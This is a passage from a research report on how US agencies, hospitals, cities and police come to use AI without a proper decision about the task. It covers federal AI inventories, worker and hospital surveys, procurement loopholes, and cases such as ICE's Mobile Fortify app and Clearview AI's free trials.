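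The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, and Homeland Security neither answered FedScoop nor posted an update. The General Services Administration published an inventory with no risk levels.

An agency that can't complete a check can also ask its chief AI officer for a waiver. FedScoop found that few agencies were using one. One of them, the Department of Energy, waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The tool was labelled "not high-impact", so it shouldn't have needed a waiver. Agencies may prefer relabelling because they have to report and publish waivers, while a change of label can leave almost no record.

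### When a use stops being high-impact

Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had flagged as risky in 2024 and downgraded in 2025, and eight that moved the other way. Nine of the 32 downgraded uses were for law enforcement at the Justice Department. One of the 32 was a system that helps FBI field offices decide which threats to look at first. Agencies explained more than half of the downgrades by saying that the AI's output was not a principal basis for a decision.

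The 2025 inventory also has a new category for uses that OMB presumes are high-impact but the agency has decided are not. It contains 110 uses, which are not included in the 445 high-impact uses. Counting them all as high-impact would raise the total by about a quarter, to 555.

Agencies may be right about many of the 110, since OMB expects them to judge each case. But the test is hard to apply when a person makes the final decision with AI advice, which is how agencies use much of their riskier AI. Friedler suggested asking whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, which officials could answer much more easily. Her version would also cover far more systems, including some that barely influence the outcome.

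The high-impact category may shrink further. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) describes August guidance from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency. OPM advised that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact, although OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it serves as a basis for federal employment decisions. OPM argues that an official who independently reviews the supporting data and evaluates the reasoning before adopting the AI's work has supplied a separate justification for the decision.

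That argument works if officials actually review the data. A recruiter with 400 applications and an AI-written ranking may read only the top 20, so the AI has effectively rejected the other 380. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, raised a similar objection, telling FedScoop that summaries and recommendations about a candidate are likely to weigh heavily on the decision. Whether a hiring tool is high-impact therefore depends on how recruiters work, which the inventory has no field to record.

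### Homeland Security's July update

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which has more than 50 high-impact uses, posted its revised inventory in July 2026, over three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared it with the January version and found that DHS had filled in most of the missing safeguard fields but emptied others.

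Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers to "presumed high-impact but determined not". It gave no reason and erased the safeguard answers it had published in January. DHS also downgraded a visa database with facial recognition, but said this was because officers use it as an advanced search function and do not base decisions on its output.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) changed the listing for a licence plate tool from deployed back to pilot and deleted its safeguard fields, all of which had previously read "in-progress". DHS lists the tool as operational since September 2025. ICE may have scaled the tool back to a real pilot or may have changed only the label. The entry doesn't show whether the tool meets M-25-21's conditions for an exempt pilot.

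DHS's January entry for a translation tool that ICE uses in immigration interviews listed it as pre-deployment. The July entry lists it as deployed, with a start date of June 2025. Officers had therefore been using a high-impact tool for about a year while the public record either omitted it or showed it as not yet in use. The pre-deployment label also meant that DHS did not have to answer questions about the tool's safeguards. DHS now describes the tool's risks and how it reduces them, and Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, praised the new entry as a good disclosure. The entry does not show whether anyone assessed those risks before officers started using the tool.

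Similarly, DHS had listed a Coast Guard camera system for spotting people in the water as a pilot, but it had been operational since September 2024. Mistakes like these make any count of deployed uses too low.

The deadline may have led ICE to retire a model it had used since 2019 to score immigrants from one to five on how likely they were to abscond, and a résumé screening tool it had introduced only in January. DHS did not answer FedScoop's questions, and the decisions may have been unrelated to the deadline. DHS also deleted the entry for a tool that helped staff sort travellers' queries. OMB tells agencies to list a discontinued use as retired for a year, so readers can't tell from the deletion whether the tool is still running.

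### What auditors found

Auditors can request nonpublic documents, and some of their findings are worse than the inventory suggests. *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026), a review by the Department of Agriculture's inspector general, examined all 82 operational uses in the department's 2024 inventory. Of these, 73 went into operation without an authorization to operate. The inspector general blamed a process that put adopting AI ahead of security and governance, and the department agreed with the finding.

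This is the clearest count of a skipped step in these records, but the step is security approval. A manager might have carefully considered the task and still neglected the security paperwork. The inspector general also picked eight uses that looked high-impact from their descriptions and asked how the department had classified them. The chief information officer's staff "had not performed or documented" the required reviews. Even with access to internal files, the inspector general did not distinguish reviews that were never done from reviews that were done but not recorded. Eight hand-picked cases also can't be used to estimate a percentage for the whole department.

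One of the department's remedies is a checklist for technology purchases, which will require staff to confirm that someone has determined the AI's impact. The chief AI officer can then refuse the purchase. This should catch some dangerous uses early, but it again ties the decision about use to the purchase, so it will miss new tasks that staff give to existing tools. The department also plans to require an impact assessment template for every use, which would help more if staff had to complete it again when the task changes.

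At the Internal Revenue Service, GAO found at least one quality problem in 62 inventory entries. Some uses took years to appear. One, a tool to identify possible insider threats, entered the inventory in June 2025, though work on it had begun in November 2022. Others were missing altogether, including tools criminal investigators use to gather information online. The officials responsible for the contract with ID.me, which verifies taxpayers' identities, did not know that the service used AI, so the agency left it out of the inventory and those officials could hardly have decided whether to allow it.

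GAO also found one entry that covered three uses. The agency had built a model to select tax returns for research audits, and two other business units later adopted it to choose which taxpayers to audit for noncompliance. GAO wanted separate entries so the agency could weigh the risks in each new setting. Agency officials disagreed, saying that all three uses had a similar goal, although for taxpayers, being selected for research is different from being suspected of noncompliance.

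The agency decides on use once a system is ready, when the business unit that wants it approves it to go into operation. In March 2025 the agency suspended the central reviews that had checked these decisions, and in February 2026 it brought some back for high-impact uses. Approvals by business units may be common elsewhere in government, but the public inventory doesn't record them.

The Small Business Administration identified no high-impact uses of AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a separate report on small-business programmes, found that the agency had paused all AI use in March 2025 except for seven pilot or pre-pilot projects. Bracken reports that the agency's inspector general later found no process for identifying high-impact uses, so the count of zero is weak evidence that there were none. If the seven exempt projects are the seven in its public inventory, the Palantir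 fraud pilot was outside both the inventory and the exemption. In July the agency said it was expanding its work with Palantir.

Completed fields also need checking. FEDagent's *VA Watchdog Flags Patient Safety Risks from AI Use* covers a preliminary memo in which VA's inspector general found that the veterans' health system had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. The memo didn't test individual entries in VA's inventory, but its finding is hard to reconcile with a full set of answers about monitoring. Even precise answers can omit important information. VA reports 98.12% accuracy for a tool that pre-fills forms about veterans' exposure to toxic substances, and has used it on more than 181,000 forms. If that rate applies to whole forms, about 3,400 contained an error, and the figure doesn't show how many of those errors a claims processor caught or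 how many affected a veteran's benefits.

### How wide the range is

A signed impact assessment is the closest thing M-25-21 has to a task approval, so the assessment row in the table can be used to estimate roughly what share of deployed high-impact uses were running without a finished assessment in early 2026. The estimate assumes that all 128 uses with an answer in that row were deployed, and that the only deployed uses with a blank were the 94 that VA had in operation before it moved four of them, for a total of 222. If VA had assessed all of its uses but not reported it, 91 of the 222, or 41%, lacked a finished assessment. If VA had assessed none of them, the figure is 185, or 83%.

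The upper figure is close to Brookings' 85%, which should be slightly higher because it counts a missing answer to any of the questions. Both assumptions could be wrong, because some agencies may have volunteered answers for pilots and others may have left deployed uses blank. The share that *began* without an assessment could also be above 83%, because agencies don't report whether they finished the other 37 assessments before or after people started using the system. But a manager may have approved some of the 91 another way, as business units do at the tax agency.

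The range has probably changed since then, because VA and DHS have filled in most of their fields. The range also covers only about a fifth of the 1,040 deployed uses. For the other 800 or so, the inventory has no fields on testing, assessment or approval, so the share that started without a decision about the task is almost entirely unknown.

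## What workers, managers and buyers report

Inventories miss unregistered uses of AI. Researchers can find some of them by asking workers what they do with AI, hospital managers whether they test it, and city officials how they got it. In one global survey, more than half of workers who use AI had used it without knowing whether they were allowed to. In another survey, many American hospitals had not tested all their predictive models on their own patients' data. Neither survey covers the order of events, so neither shows how often people start using AI for a task before anyone approves it.

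### What workers admit to

The broadest evidence on workers comes from the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025). Academics led the study in partnership with KPMG, a consulting firm that sells advice on AI. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) reports a sample of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, surveyed between November 2024 and January 2025. The school's *Media and Events* page puts the number of workers at more than 32,000. The answers are now about two years old, and AI use has spread since.

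The researchers asked workers "At your work, how often have you…" and listed things they might have done with AI. Workers answered anonymously on a scale from "never" to "very often".

| What the worker had done | At least once | Which failure it could reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI tools without knowing whether it was allowed | 56% | Unapproved tool or unapproved task |
| Uploaded company information into a public AI tool | 48% | Mostly unapproved tools |
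| Used AI in ways that contravene policies or guidelines | 44% | Unapproved tool or unapproved task |
| Used AI in ways that could seem inappropriate | 47% | Possibly neither |
| Relied on AI output without evaluating it | 66% | Neither; this is careless use, whatever the approval |

These percentages appear to cover only workers who use AI. Since 27% of employees said they never use it at work, the 44% who had contravened a policy would be about 32% of all employees, and the 56% would be about 41%. The 44% includes 13 percentage points from people who answered "rarely". University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025) also found that 44% had contravened policies or guidelines in the Australian results.

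A worker who uses AI without knowing whether it is allowed either never received a clear answer about that use or doesn't remember one. The use isn't necessarily a breach, since the employer may have had no objection.

The survey doesn't separate unapproved tools from unapproved uses of approved tools. When asked how they got their AI tools, 70% of respondents said they used free public ones, 42% used tools from their employer and 18% paid for public tools themselves. Respondents could give more than one answer, so many presumably use both their employer's tools and their own. The 70% figure doesn't measure unapproved tools, because an employer can allow staff to use the free version of ChatGPT.

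Many workers said their organisation had no policy on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. When the researchers asked whether there was a policy or guidance, 34% said there was none, 41% said there was one guiding its use, 6% said there was a ban, and 19% didn't know. A worker at a company with no policy could paste a customer list into a chatbot without breaking any AI rule, although this might well break a privacy law.

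University of Melbourne and KPMG also found that uploading sensitive material and similar behaviour was most common where employers had banned generative AI (67%), followed by workplaces with a policy guiding its use (56%) and those with no policy (33%). They suggest that bans may be ineffective. That could be true, but this comparison is weak evidence for it. Workers can only contravene a policy that exists, and under a ban every use of generative AI is a contravention, so the question itself inflates the 67% figure. Employers may also have introduced bans because their staff were already uploading things they shouldn't.

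Lack of approval doesn't seem to keep many employees from using AI. Among those who never used it at work, 14% (about 4% of all employees) said a reason was that AI tools were not approved or allowed. Far more said the tools were not helpful or required for their work.

The researchers warn that workers may underreport bad behaviour because they want to look good. Self-reports are also least likely to identify the workers who are surest that access means permission. Suppose a caseworker at the benefits agency uses the licensed assistant to look for suspicious claims. If she wonders whether this is allowed, she will appear in the 56%. But if she assumes that her account gives her permission, she will truthfully answer "never" to the questions about policy, and the survey will miss her.

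Workers and managers may also mean different things by "approved". To a worker, it might mean that IT installed the tool, that a supervisor once said "go ahead", or that nobody has objected. A compliance officer might count only a recorded approval for the task. A better survey would ask workers what they last used their employer's AI tool for and who told them they could use it for that, then ask their managers the same questions.

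Supervisors often don't explain the rules for using AI. Of the 388 students in *Health Professional Students' Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence During Clinical Placements*, only a small minority recalled a supervisor telling them about their legal responsibilities or the local conditions for using it. Only 18 of the 372 who answered a question on training agreed that staff were trained to use AI clinically. Students on placement are not employees, and some may have forgotten what they heard. But a hospital could have a sensible policy that few people working on its wards know about.

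### What hospitals test

Another failure is approving a system without evidence. Hospital surveys bear on this because they cover whether hospitals test AI on their own data. Each year the American Hospital Association sends a technology survey to hospital chief executives and asks them to have the person who knows most about the hospital's health IT complete it. ASTP/ONC, the US health department's technology office, published the 2024 answers in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025). Between April and September 2024, 2,253 non-federal acute care hospitals responded, a response rate of 51%.

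Hospitals that used predictive AI, such as a model that estimates which patients will develop sepsis, reported what share of their models had been "evaluated using data from your hospital or health system". They answered separately for accuracy, bias and checks after the model was in place. The last column below shows the remainder after subtracting the published answers.

| Type of check, 2024 | All or most models | Some or few | Don't know | None |
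|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% | About 3% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% | About 5% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after implementation | 58% | 20% | 18% | About 3% |

Almost no hospitals said they tested nothing, but many more didn't know whether they tested, even though the survey was meant for the person best placed to answer. One reason may be that hospitals spread the responsibility. Three-quarters said more than one group or official was accountable for evaluating models, and a quarter named four. A clinical committee might have test results that the chief information officer has never seen. Or nobody may have run the test because each group thought another had done it.

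Reports on the 2023 survey made hospitals sound worse than they were. McDill (2025), summarising research by Paige Nong and colleagues in *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy*, wrote that fewer than half of the hospitals using AI tools had evaluated them for potential bias. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that 44% had tested for bias and 61% for accuracy. These figures seem to count only hospitals that checked most or all of their models. ASTP/ONC found that 73% had checked at least a few models for bias in 2023.

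*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) combines the 2024 answers about the three checks. Among hospitals that used predictive models, 46.7% ran all three checks on most or all of their models, and 32.6% ran none of the three on most of their models. The paper describes the second group as following none of the practices, but that group includes hospitals that tested some of their models. The share that did no testing at all is much smaller than 32.6%.

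The 71% may include hospitals that tested their models only after they started using them. A hospital that introduced a sepsis model in January and first checked its accuracy in November could still count the model as evaluated. The share of these hospitals that tested most of their models for accuracy before relying on them is therefore at most 71%, or at most 86% if all the hospitals that answered "don't know" had in fact tested most of theirs. The true share could be far lower. A hospital that skipped local validation may still have relied on published studies or the supplier's results, which are weaker evidence.

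The phrase "hospital or health system" also inflates the answers, because a rural hospital could report that its model had passed an accuracy check when its parent company had run the check on patients at a large city hospital. This may partly explain why 76% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems reported checking most or all of their models for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent hospitals. The share for independent hospitals had fallen from 44% a year earlier.

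Unlike many surveys of AI use, this one includes plenty of small organisations. About half the hospitals in Everson and colleagues' weighted sample had fewer than 100 beds. The weights correct for differences in response by size, ownership and region, but not for hospitals that ignored the survey because they had little testing to report. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) lists reasons Nong and colleagues thought hospitals might skip thorough testing, including cost, a lack of technical skill and a belief that nobody requires it.

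The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) added questions about whether hospitals had evaluated their generative AI. The American Hospital Association (2026) kept these questions and, for a few tools such as sepsis alerts, added one on whether the tool was "in routine use (i.e., not in piloting)", which helps to separate pilots from routine use. Neither version covers whether the evaluation came before use, which would take one more question.

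### Generative AI arrived faster than the tests

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, used answers from 2,203 hospitals surveyed between April and October 2025. They found that 77% used generative AI, most often to draft clinical notes from recordings of appointments. They describe this as more than double the 2024 rate, which slightly overstates the growth because the 2024 figure of 31.5% counted only AI built into a hospital's electronic health record system. The comparable figure for 2025 is 61%, nearly double. Hospitals using AI reported an average of about nine of 16 listed uses, so one decision to adopt AI could hardly have settled all of them. The study measured adoption, uses and suppliers, but not local evaluation.

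Everson and colleagues used the 2024 answers to compare hospitals that already used generative AI with those planning to start within a year. After adjustment for other differences, hospitals that ran all three checks on most of their predictive models were 12 percentage points less likely to be in the group already using it than hospitals that ran only one. The more careful hospitals may have taken longer to decide.

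But adoption didn't simply rise as testing fell. Without adjustment, 28% of hospitals that ran none of the three checks on most of their models already used generative AI, compared with 61% of those that ran one and 40% of those that ran all three. Hospitals with no regular testing may have lacked the money or staff to adopt anything, but they still made up about 23% of the hospitals in this comparison that already used generative AI. The survey measured how hospitals tested their older predictive models, so it doesn't show whether they tested their generative AI tools.

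Of the hospitals that got predictive AI from the company that supplied their record system, 48% already used generative AI, compared with 12% of the other hospitals using predictive models. Everson and colleagues suggest that what the main supplier offers and what the hospital can afford may drive adoption more than the hospital's ability to test AI. If so, a hospital's earlier choice of record system does much to determine which AI it uses.

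Commercial surveys have more recent figures on governance but are less useful here. Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not* covers a survey of finance chiefs by the Healthcare Financial Management Association and Eliciting Insights, a strategy and market research firm. In the second quarter of 2025, 70% said their organisation had some kind of AI governance process, up from 41% in 2024. A committee that meets twice a year would count as such a process even if it didn't review individual uses.

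The Advisory Board (2025) reports on a survey of 182 hospital leaders that Black Book Research, another market research company, ran in October and November 2025. Eighty percent found it hard to verify suppliers' AI claims without formal governance, and 70% had seen at least one AI pilot fail because of weak endpoints, a poor fit with the hospital's workflow or gaps in the data. Hospitals run pilots partly to find out whether a tool works, so a failed pilot doesn't necessarily mean that the approval process failed. *The VIBE-HI framework* cites a 2025 survey of 650 hospital leaders in which only 29% had enforced policies on keeping an inventory of their AI. The other 71% may still review new tools, but they would struggle to show which ones they had reviewed.

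These surveys would all miss a nurse who uses ChatGPT on her own phone. *Workplace Policy Awareness, Training, and Supervisory Support* contrasts the clinical systems that hospitals select and manage with general-purpose tools that any clinician can get for free. A hospital could truthfully report that it had tested every model it owned even if its staff used others.

### How AI gets past the purchasing department

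Johnson and colleagues invited eight cities to take part, and seven agreed. Between December 2023 and June 2024, they spoke to the 19 city employees for 60 to 90 minutes each and asked them to walk through how their city would buy an AI system. They also read the cities' purchasing handbooks and AI policies where they could get them.

Price thresholds let staff buy cheap things on their own, often with a government purchasing card. They work reasonably well for office furniture but badly for AI, because a subscription that costs less than a desk chair can process the records of everyone in the city. An IT director in one city said his department often learned of these purchases only afterward.

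Other tools cost nothing. Staff can use a free service or a free trial, which is how the facial recognition company Clearview AI reached many police officers, and universities and companies sometimes donate systems. *Want Accountable AI in Government?* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025) describes how Palantir gave the New Orleans police software that helped decide where to send officers. Because the software was free, it did not trigger the city's usual checks, such as debate and approval by the city council. Council members didn't know about the partnership, and the public learned of it only in 2018.

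The New Orleans case shows how a missed purchase review differs from a missed task approval. Somebody in the police department presumably decided to use the software to direct patrols, but did so without involving the people who were supposed to check such decisions.

Vendors can also add AI features to software that an organisation already owns. Vendors told some of the cities that they could not opt out of new AI features, and several employees struggled to turn off features in software their cities depended on. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker, but few cities could stop paying for their payroll system in the same way. OMB suggests that federal agencies consider asking for advance notice of new features, but notice would be of limited help to a city that can't refuse them.

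Hospitals are likely to meet this problem more often. *The VIBE-HI framework* describes a product that Epic, the largest supplier of hospital record systems, announced in March 2026. It lets any staff member set up AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) without writing code. A hospital could gain dozens of new uses without a new supplier. Buyers also tend to trust the suppliers they know. In the finance chiefs' survey, reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *AI adoption is outpacing health system governance*, 80% of 233 health systems thought existing vendors and their partners had a significant advantage over newcomers in getting pilots. Those health systems might well give a familiar supplier's new feature less scrutiny, though the survey didn't cover that.

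Staff are most likely to use approved tools for unapproved tasks when existing software gains a new feature. The software's contract and security review predate the feature, but staff see it appear in a program their employer provides and have little reason to think they need to ask permission.

Finally, a city can join a contract that another government has already negotiated, which buyers call piggybacking. This saves months of work, and small cities may get better prices than they would alone. But Johnson and colleagues found that cities often did not renegotiate these contracts, so the contracts lacked any terms the cities had written for AI, such as a right to audit its performance. The first government may have examined the system closely, but for purposes the second may not share.

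In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of other US federal agencies, announced deals giving them access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools for $1 each. Edwards (2025), in *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement*, argues that agencies may now bring in AI faster and on a larger scale, and become dependent on the two companies. This is an opinion piece, and it doesn't show that any agency skipped a review. The concern about speed is reasonable, though, because a department may not have to explain what a $1 system is for, as it usually would for a $2 million one.

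Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI reaches cities by routes like these rather than through formal competition. This is probably right, given how much AI is free or comes inside other products, but they did not count acquisitions. Their interviewees mostly worked in IT or purchasing and could describe only the tools they knew about. Ten of the 19 worked for cities with more than 500,000 residents, and only three for cities with fewer than 200,000. Small cities might use fewer AI tools, or they might use the same ones without anyone assigned to check them.

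### Reviews that buyers added

Some cities have partly closed these gaps. One centrally reviews anything that involves an outside company, including gifts. Three of the seven had set up a separate AI review, in which trained IT staff assess a tool before the city acquires it. This review can cover free and cheap tools that the purchasing department would never see. One large city built its review into the online system it already used for all purchases, so staff were fairly confident of catching new AI.

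A review only helps if the reviewer can reject the purchase. In a city that had made AI reviews mandatory, an official asked a vendor for basic information about how well its model performed. When the vendor said this was "proprietary", she refused the purchase. Reviewers in other cities had no such power, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards. This is a particularly clear case of approval without evidence, because the city had asked for the evidence and knew it was missing.

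Reviewers also need to know how to judge vendors' answers. A privacy manager in one large city said her department asked vendors for accuracy statistics but could not tell whether the numbers were acceptable. Existing guidance lets cities set their own thresholds. This is defensible, since an error rate that is fine for sorting emails could be terrible for deciding where to send police, but it leaves the hardest part of the decision to people who told the researchers they weren't equipped to make it. Some cities did turn technical information into limits on use. When a drone company disclosed where its autonomous system performed poorly, the city wrote a usage policy that kept the drones out of those environments.

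The new AI reviews still begin when an employee wants to acquire something. They will therefore miss cases where staff use a tool they already have for a new task, as will the Department of Agriculture's planned checklist.

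## Cases from agencies and companies

Individual cases sometimes show how an organisation came to use an AI system without properly deciding whether it should, which surveys and inventories rarely do. The best documented recent case is Mobile Fortify, a face recognition app used by US immigration officers. Clearview AI's free trials for police, a New York City chatbot and a pharmacy chain's use of AI to look for shoplifters went wrong in different ways. But the police equipment company Axon examined one use of AI before selling it and decided not to sell it.

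### How ICE got a face recognition app

ICE officers use Mobile Fortify, an app on their government phones, to photograph people's faces. The app sends the photograph to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), another DHS agency. Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight* reports that CBP's Traveler Verification Service, a system for checking people who enter or leave the country, then looks for a matching face. If it finds none, the officer can photograph the person's fingerprints and search a second database. A match can give the officer the person's name, date of birth and possible citizenship status.

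ICE did not buy the matching software. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* lists the supplier as NEC, a Japanese technology company that has a contract with CBP but not with ICE. The ICE entry, published in January 2026, lists 20 May 2025 as the date the app went into operation and confirms that it had a security authorization. ICE also reported that it "did not train, test, or evaluate the AI models" behind the app.

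CBP had used the software at airports and border crossings. Neither that experience nor ICE's own knowledge of street stops gave ICE evidence that the software worked in street stops. Sharing a system between agencies is still sensible, since it avoids paying for it twice.

### Who approved the task

Reason's *Don't Want ICE To Scan Your Face* (2025) reports that only ICE agents and officers, a small group of CBP administrators and some officers who help with removals had access to the facial recognition app. ICE then told everyone in its Enforcement and Removal Operations to use the app on "people whose identity ICE officers do not know", according to a leaked email described in Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*.

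That email is the closest thing to a task approval in the public record. It names the users and the task, so ICE officers who scanned strangers were following instructions rather than finding a new use for the tool on their own. But it doesn't show what evidence their managers had considered.

Under M-25-21, the impact assessment should contain the evidence and the signature accepting the risk. In January 2026, eight months after launch, ICE listed the app as deployed and high-impact but reported that the assessment, testing, independent review, fail-safe and appeal process were all still in progress. In the field for potential impacts, ICE wrote that it would identify them during the assessment. Its answer on operator training described monitoring protocols and was apparently pasted from the field above.

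Officers had used the app more than 100,000 times by then, according to a lawsuit by Illinois and Chicago cited in Vanderbilt Law School's *Eyes Everywhere*. CBP, which has its own entry for the app, reported "sufficient monitoring protocols", while ICE was still developing its protocols, according to WIRED magazine, as quoted in Techdirt's *ICE, CBP Knew Facial Recognition App Couldn’t Do What DHS Says*.

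An assessment finished in spring 2026 could not have informed ICE's decision to launch in May 2025, so the April 2026 deadline is a poor defence of that decision. The deadline may excuse ICE for not having completed the paperwork by the launch, although OMB had issued M-25-21 almost seven weeks earlier.

Democratic staff on the House Homeland Security Committee state in their summary of the *Realigning Mobile Phone Biometrics for American Privacy Protection Act*, a bill to restrict the app, that DHS deployed the app while it was still in beta testing. The staff work for the bill's sponsors, but their account fits ICE's own answer about testing.

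### The dispute over the privacy assessment

DHS briefly reviewed the app's effect on privacy before the launch. The department uses a screening form, called a privacy threshold analysis, to find out whether a new system needs a full privacy impact assessment. Biometric Update notes that under DHS policy the form is a first step and does not authorise anything by itself.

The ICE and CBP privacy officers who completed the form concluded that Mobile Fortify "requires a Privacy Impact Assessment", along with a public notice about the records it creates. They also concluded that "existing privacy documentation is sufficient", as the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) quotes in a letter it signed with 24 other organisations. The officers seem to have thought that ICE already had the required assessment, one done in 2019 for its Enforcement Integrated Database.

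The dispute is therefore about whether the 2019 assessment fits the new use. EPIC points out that the assessment covers fingerprints and photographs of people whom ICE is investigating or trying to remove. With Mobile Fortify, officers can scan anyone they meet. ICE's best argument is probably that the app is only a new way to search existing government databases, but a scan also adds to those databases. 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App* reports that people cannot decline, and that DHS keeps the photographs for 15 years even if they show US citizens. Biometric Update adds that the records include the location and that DHS keeps them even when there is no match. The critics have the stronger argument, and ICE's own email supports it, since an assessment about known suspects is a strange basis for scanning people whom officers can't identify.

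EPIC dates the form 12 May 2025, eight days before the launch, while the Immigration Policy Tracking Project and Biometric Update put it in February. On either date, officials had completed a review of how DHS would handle personal data before officers used the app. That review did not establish how often the app would name the wrong person.

An earlier DHS rule, Directive 026-11, issued in 2023, required bias testing and oversight by privacy and civil rights offices. According to EPIC, it also barred officers from using a face recognition match as the sole basis for enforcement. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet* reports that Illinois alleges DHS rescinded the directive on or before 14 February 2025. WIRED's records, quoted by Techdirt, link the app's quick approval in May to the removal of department-wide limits and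 the dismantling of central privacy reviews.

If these accounts are right, DHS had a separate check on whether the app could be used and removed that check before the launch, so nobody simply overlooked the difference between having the app and being allowed to use it. Reminding officials of that difference would then have done little good.

### Why a street photograph is hard to match

WIRED also reported that Mobile Fortify can't "verify" who someone is, although DHS says it does. Verification checks a face against one claimed identity, such as the one in a traveller's passport. On the street there may be no claimed identity, so the software has to search many faces and return possible matches. If the person isn't in the database, every name the software suggests is wrong.

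Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that a DHS face-scanning app draws on more than 1.2 billion face images. If a system compared one photograph with all of them and wrongly declared a match once in every million comparisons, a single scan would produce about 1,200 false matches. This is not an estimate of the app's error rate, because real systems can search smaller sets and require closer matches. But an error rate that would be excellent for checking one passport could produce too many false matches for a search of this size to be useful.

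Photographs taken on the street are also worse than those taken at the border, where officers can ask a traveller to stand still in good light. Someone stopped on a street may be moving or half turned away. EPIC cites research showing that accuracy falls with poor images and that error rates are higher for women and people of colour. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reports that the app has made mistakes and that officers have used it on American citizens.

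The harm from a false match depends on what the officer does next. EPIC says that CBP checks other sources, such as identity documents, when there is a problem with a match. Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues* covers a report by three advocacy groups claiming that ICE officers can treat a match as final, and says that an officer could disregard even a birth certificate. If that is true, CBP and ICE have different use cases although they run the same software, and ICE needed much stronger evidence than CBP did.

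### DHS's answer and the app's status

DHS told the Washington Post that Mobile Fortify operates under "formal privacy oversight" and "strict limits" on data access, use and retention, according to Vanderbilt Law School. The privacy form gives the first claim some support. Neither claim addresses the concern about accuracy. At other times, DHS has refused to confirm or deny which methods its officers use.

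Cox reports that ICE and CBP were still scanning people on the street in June 2026, two months after the April deadline. FedScoop found four uses newly retired in DHS's July inventory, and Mobile Fortify was not among them. ICE may have finished its safeguards by April and published them late, had a waiver, or continued without complying. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that people should have "pretty big questions" about what happened between April and July.

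Current outside checks may not settle whether the app is fit for street stops. DHS Office of Inspector General (2026) told two senators that it had announced an audit on 4 February, but the audit's title concerns the security of biometric and personal data. The Illinois lawsuit was still open in November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security* (2026). It mainly challenges the deployment of Border Patrol agents to the state, so the court could decide it without ruling on face recognition.

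DHS has also been extending the technology to local police. CBP offered them an app called Mobile Identify until December 2025. Cox reports that ICE now plans to give an app with much of Mobile Fortify's capability to potentially more than 1,000 local agencies. Anderson (2026) found in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* that some already had it. Officers could use it in traffic stops and jail bookings, according to Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*.

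DHS completed a new privacy threshold analysis for this app rather than carrying over the old approval. But Nate Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union told Cox that the new users, local police, would be making immigration decisions for which they have no training. The analysis is a form about data collection and is unlikely to resolve that lack of training.

### Clearview AI's free trials

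Officers received Mobile Fortify through an official launch, but many got Clearview AI individually. Clearview AI lets police search for a face among photographs copied from social media and other websites. The New York Times reported in January 2020 that the company gave officers 30-day free trials, and that officers who liked the product then urged their departments to buy it. An officer on a trial could acquire the system, gain access to it and use it on a real suspect in the same afternoon.

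BuzzFeed News obtained data on who had used Clearview before February 2020. In April 2021 it published a list of 1,803 publicly funded agencies whose employees appeared in the data, including police forces, prosecutors' offices and some schools. When reporters contacted them, 335 agencies confirmed that employees had tried or used the product, 210 denied it and 1,161 did not respond. Leaders at many agencies had not known that employees were using it, and five agencies said they would pause or ban its use.

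The count includes any agency where even one employee ran a few searches, so it doesn't show how many agencies adopted Clearview. Some of those employees may have had a supervisor's permission. But a leader who had never heard of the product can't have decided which investigations it was suitable for.

Some leaders made that decision once they found out. New Jersey's attorney general, Gurbir Grewal, first heard of Clearview in January 2020, the same week he told the state's prosecutors to stop using it. Toronto's police chief ordered his officers to stop in February 2020, about four months after they had started. In Los Angeles, BuzzFeed News found that more than 25 police employees had run about 475 searches. The department banned commercial face recognition services in November 2020 but still let officers search a county database of booking photographs, a distinction that a department can't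 make by blocking a website.

Those orders show that a late decision can still work, but they could not undo the searches officers had already run or any arrests that followed. Clearview later moved to ordinary contracts. Biometric Update reports that ICE awarded it one worth up to $9.2 million in September 2025, and CBP signed one for $225,000 in February 2026.

### Two pilots that weren't small

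New York City's chatbot for business owners had an explicit task and open approval from the city's leaders. Mayor Eric Adams launched it in October 2023 as a pilot on MyCity, the city's website for services, to answer questions about local rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and anyone could use it.

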